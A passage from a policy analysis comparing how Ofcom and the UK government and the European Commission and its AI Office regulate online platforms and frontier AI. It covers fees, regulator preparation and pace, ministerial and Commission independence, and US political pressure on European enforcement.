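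Developers could afford a fee. At the Commission's average cost per official, 100 more evaluators would cost about €24 million a year, or €2 million per developer if a dozen split it equally. For a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion, that is 0.01%. Even if the right people cost three times as much, the share would be 0.03%, roughly what Ofcom expected to charge platforms. The EU would do better to base the fee on revenue, as Ofcom does, than to cap it as a share of profit, as the DSA does, because a frontier developer can have billions in revenue and still make a loss after paying for computing power.

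With so few companies paying, each would notice any increase, and the fee decisions would probably end up in court, as the DSA's did. That is a reason to put the fee formula in the law itself. It would also be sensible to let the regulator carry over unspent fees, since the DSA experience suggests the money will arrive before the regulator can find the staff.

### Ofcom's preparations before the Act

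Ofcom started preparing to regulate online safety in 2020, three years before the Online Safety Act became law. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reviewed these preparations in July 2023 and judged that Ofcom had made a good start but still had significant risks to manage. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee questioned Ofcom and the responsible department about the review that December (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

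Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the committee that Ofcom had started almost from nothing, because no regulator elsewhere had attempted anything on this scale. Its staff first researched the harms people experienced online, then looked at how companies were tackling and measuring them. They ran pilots with some of the bigger platforms to learn what data the companies already collected, and found that it did not include everything a regulator would need. Ofcom as a whole was growing from about 950 people to an expected 1,500, partly by hiring from technology companies.

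Parliament kept changing Ofcom's job by adding duties to the Bill as it went through, including those on sites that publish their own pornography. But Dawes thought the delays had probably helped, since Ofcom was able to publish its first consultation within weeks of the Act becoming law. The delays shifted some of the cost to before the Act.

Her team's forecasts at that hearing were only partly right. Ofcom promised to finish the codes on illegal content and children, and its rules for pornography sites, by the end of April 2025, and it did. It also expected to publish the register of categorised services by the end of 2024, but didn't publish it until July 2026. Ofcom had much more control over the codes than over the register, and a witness warned the MPs that an election could delay the register.

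The AI Office had a comparable amount of time to prepare, since the Commission set it up in early 2024 and it gained its enforcement powers two and a half years later. Its subject was harder, because the models it was preparing to evaluate kept changing. The UK's AI Security Institute has been testing models since its early days, so a future British regulator could start with people who already know how to do it, an advantage the UK has not used.

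### Slow and cautious?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry into the Online Safety Act on 27 July 2026. According to *UK online safety regime and regulator face new parliamentary scrutiny* (Figueiredo, 2026), the committee cited evidence that the Act was "not working as well as it should" and planned to examine Ofcom's pace, interpretation of the law and enforcement.

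Campaigners had been making this complaint for more than a year. When Ofcom announced its children's codes in April 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation called its implementation of the Act a "disaster". MPs put this criticism to Dawes the following month in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). She disagreed that the codes were weak and pointed out that enforcement was only starting. But she accepted that the real test would be whether companies changed their systems and people reported less harm.

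Ofcom's own principles give some support to the charge that it is too cautious. It says it operates with "a bias against intervention", though it also promises to act promptly when it needs to. That bias makes more sense for a telecoms regulator worried about stifling competition than under a law that Parliament passed because it thought companies were doing too little. The Online Safety Act Network asked Ofcom why its account of good regulation mentioned innovation, investment and growth but not safety. Ofcom left the question out of its summary of responses, so the group asked again the next year.

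Ofcom's record on speed is less damning. In 2025/26 it took an average of 23 weeks to publish a decision after an online safety consultation closed. The average across all its work was 15 weeks, but telecoms decisions took 25 and spectrum decisions 22. Ofcom seems to make online safety decisions at about the speed it considers normal for a complicated subject. That may still be too slow for harms that spread within hours.

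Griffiths set out Ofcom's defence in May 2026, before the inquiry opened. The Act covers more than 130 priority offences as well as all those services, and Ofcom was enforcing it while still writing some of the rules and preparing for new duties from the government. He argued that Ofcom would achieve nothing lasting if it spread itself too thinly. He also claimed that it had opened more online safety investigations over the past year than any of its international peers.

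He also argues that investigations are often the wrong tool, because supervisors who know a company well can get changes sooner and with less effort. He credits months of such work for the spread of age checks. This is plausible and fits what happened with Snapchat's risk assessment. Outsiders can count investigations, but supervision happens in private conversations, so they have to trust Ofcom's account of what it achieved.

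Ofcom seems to have recognised this. In March 2026 its board discussed writing to Snap, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Roblox with four demands on child safety, and publishing both the demands and a summary of the replies. Ofcom described this in the minutes as "a shift in Ofcom's public posture" (Ofcom, 2026).

The law firm Lewis Silkin asks in *House of Lords Committee seeks views on Online Safety Act* whether the problem lies in implementation, Ofcom's willingness to enforce or the design of the law. The evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on the failure. Parliament is mostly to blame for the late register and the limits on blocking orders. Ofcom chose how much proof to demand before adding a measure to its codes, and the statute alone is unlikely to explain the twenty months without visible action on "com groups".

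Ofcom's officials gave evidence to the inquiry on 15 September. According to the inquiry's UK Parliament page, the peers later heard from people who helped shape the Act, including Baroness Kidron and Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft Bill. These witnesses may be well placed to judge how far Ofcom has departed from what Parliament wanted, but they also have a stake in the answer.

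### What ministers can do to Ofcom

Ofcom answers to Parliament, and ministers cannot tell it which company to investigate or fine, but they have a good deal of influence over everything else. The government appoints Ofcom's chair and sets strategic priorities that Ofcom must take into account. Ministers also decide when many parts of the Online Safety Act take effect. For instance, the UK government's *Communications Act 2003 fourteenth report* lists regulations from March 2025 that brought into force the duty to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency.

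Ministers also set the revenue threshold for fees. Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, accepted the £250 million that Ofcom had recommended, so the minister's power made no difference in this case. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, created a power that matters more for AI. It lets the government bring more generative AI services under the OSA. A minister could use this power to close the gap in the OSA's coverage of private chatbot conversations, or could decline to use it in order to please an investor.

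The AI Security Institute has much less protection. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They may have been right to narrow its work, but they could do it without a vote in Parliament. The department that runs the institute also seeks investment from the companies whose models the institute tests. There is no evidence that this has changed a test result, but outsiders have no good way to check.

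### The Commission as politician and enforcer

The European Commission combines jobs that the UK keeps apart. It proposes EU laws, negotiates trade agreements for the member states, and decides whether a company has broken the DSA or the AI Act. According to a recruitment notice (European Commission, 2025), the two directorates that enforce the DSA also work on policy and on other platform laws. The commissioners, who are politicians nominated by national governments, make the most important decisions.

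The DSA requires national Digital Services Coordinators to act with complete independence, but it creates no separate body to make the decisions it assigns to the Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but a commissioner can still worry about how a fine will affect a trade deal that a colleague is negotiating.

The clearest example of the danger of giving a politician enforcement powers came in August 2024. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, published a letter to Elon Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded him of X's duties to limit harmful content. The Commission said afterwards that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with his colleagues. No case followed from the letter, but Breton had appeared to warn a platform about an interview with a presidential candidate, and American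 critics have cited the letter ever since.

There is a case for keeping the Commission as enforcer. The elected European Parliament can dismiss it, courts review its fines, and a political body may stand up to a foreign government better than a small agency could. An independent EU enforcer would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but member states would have to agree to create it, and whoever controlled its budget could still influence it.

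### Pressure from Washington

The second Trump administration has treated European platform law as an attack on American companies and American speech. Its main steps in the first year, along with those of its allies in Congress, were:

- 21 February 2025: President Trump signs a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that target American technology companies.
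- 28 May 2025: Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announces visa restrictions on foreign officials who "censor" Americans.
- 25 July 2025: Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee publish a report that calls the DSA a foreign censorship threat.
- 25 August 2025: Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries with digital rules he considers discriminatory.
- 16 December 2025: the US trade representative names European companies that could face retaliation, including the AI developer Mistral.
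- 23 December 2025: the State Department bars Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country.

In February 2026 the House committee published a second report. This has affected the UK too. Two of the four campaigners are British, and in August 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned American companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy the DSA or the OSA might break American law.

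The serious free-speech argument concerns indirect effects. Platforms usually find it cheaper to apply one set of content rules worldwide, so pressure from Brussels can change what people in the United States are allowed to post. A company facing a fine based on its worldwide turnover will remove doubtful posts to be safe. A duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is also vague enough for officials to pressure companies over lawful opinions. The House report supports this argument with internal documents, including material from a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as hate speech.

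European officials reply that other laws, not the DSA, define which speech is illegal, and that the DSA applies in the EU to companies from every country. It also gives users rights against the platforms, such as the right to know why their content was removed and to appeal. After the visa bans, the Commission defended its right to regulate its own market and promised to respond to unjustified measures.

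The reply is convincing for the fine on X, since the decision did not require X to remove any posts. It is less convincing for the duties on civic debate, where the Commission has never made clear what a platform may safely leave alone. The OSA is more open to criticism over jurisdiction, because Ofcom has tried to fine American forums with no British offices.

*Big Tech Pays, Censorship Industry Collects*, by the American campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, argues that platforms' fees pay for a growing network of contractors and policy organisations that help the Commission to censor. It acknowledges that fees and fines are legally separate. The Commission's accounts give the claim only limited support. Of the €21.41 million in fee income that the Commission spent on operations in 2025, about three-quarters went on computing and on expertise in intellectual property. Nine contracts,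 on subjects such as financial scams, illegal content and the protection of minors, cost a total of €3.54 million.

### What the pressure has changed

The best-documented example of trade concerns affecting a case comes from competition law. In early September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission delayed a fine on Google's advertising business after the trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days.

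The evidence is weaker for the DSA. PYMNTS, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that officials feared provoking a trade war or pushing the United States closer to Russia over Ukraine. Damien Geradin, a competition lawyer who has represented opponents of Google, said that the US administration's stance had made enforcement harder. Some members of the European Parliament called the Commission's efforts "too little, too late". These accounts show that officials were worried, but not that they dropped or softened a case.

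Late hiring and difficult evidence explain much of the Commission's slowness, even without American pressure. If that pressure were the main cause, cases against Chinese-owned companies should have moved noticeably faster. Some did, such as Temu's, but the Commission took slightly longer to reach preliminary findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes" than on Meta's scam advertisements. The comparison is rough, since TikTok had its own political troubles in the United States and no two cases need the same work.

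Enforcement against American companies continued, as the fine on X and the findings against Meta show. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* counts two DSA fines by the summer of 2026, the larger of them on Temu. That may be because fining a Chinese-owned marketplace is politically easier than fining an American company. It may also be because Temu's breach concerned dangerous products and a poor risk assessment, which are arguably more serious than X's misleading checkmark.

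Political pressure may have more effect on the laws than on enforcement cases. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) asks whether the Commission's programme to simplify EU rules is better enforcement or "regulatory capitulation to power". Companies and campaigners can't easily prove that a case stalled for political reasons, but they at least know the case exists. When the Commission decides not to propose a duty, there is no file to ask about. European businesses also have their own reasons to want simpler rules, so nobody can cleanly separate American influence from theirs.

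No published evidence shows that Ofcom dropped a case because of American pressure. Ofcom kept fining 4chan while 4chan was suing it in Washington. The pressure is more likely to affect what UK ministers propose, including whether they introduce a frontier AI bill.

### Is AI enforcement more exposed?

The AI Office will find it harder to look even-handed than the DSA's enforcers have. The DSA's targets have included Chinese-owned companies from the start, while most leading frontier developers are American. The first formal investigations under the AI Act are likely to concern OpenAI and Anthropic, and an American president could present these investigations as an attack on the country's most important industry. The Office is also part of the Commission, so the commissioners who handle trade disputes would help decide the cases.

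Europe also depends on these companies more than it depends on any social network. If X left the EU, its users would be annoyed but would go elsewhere. Businesses and public bodies that have built a model into their work could not replace it as easily, and the best alternatives are often American or Chinese. Europe also needs American chips, so Trump's threat about exports matters here. Access to the strongest models could become leverage in negotiations too, particularly access for defenders who need them to find software flaws before attackers do.

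The US government would have a weaker argument against foreign rules on frontier AI than against the online safety laws. Requiring a company to isolate its cyber tests is hard to describe as censorship. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and most of the big American developers signed the EU's code. The victims of a badly run test may also be American, as Hugging Face was. An administration could still object to foreign fines on principle, but it would be defending a company against duties similar to those the company already has at home.

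On balance, AI enforcement is probably more exposed to interference, because threats can work without a good argument. The Commission could make interference easier to detect by setting itself deadlines for each stage of a case, explaining any delay in public, and recording whether commissioners with other portfolios had asked for a change. These steps would not stop a determined government, but they would make it harder to arrange favours discreetly.

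The British position is weaker still, because the AI Security Institute cannot bring cases or impose fines. A company that disliked its findings could stop sending it models, and ministers would then have to decide whether to complain to a business whose investment they wanted.
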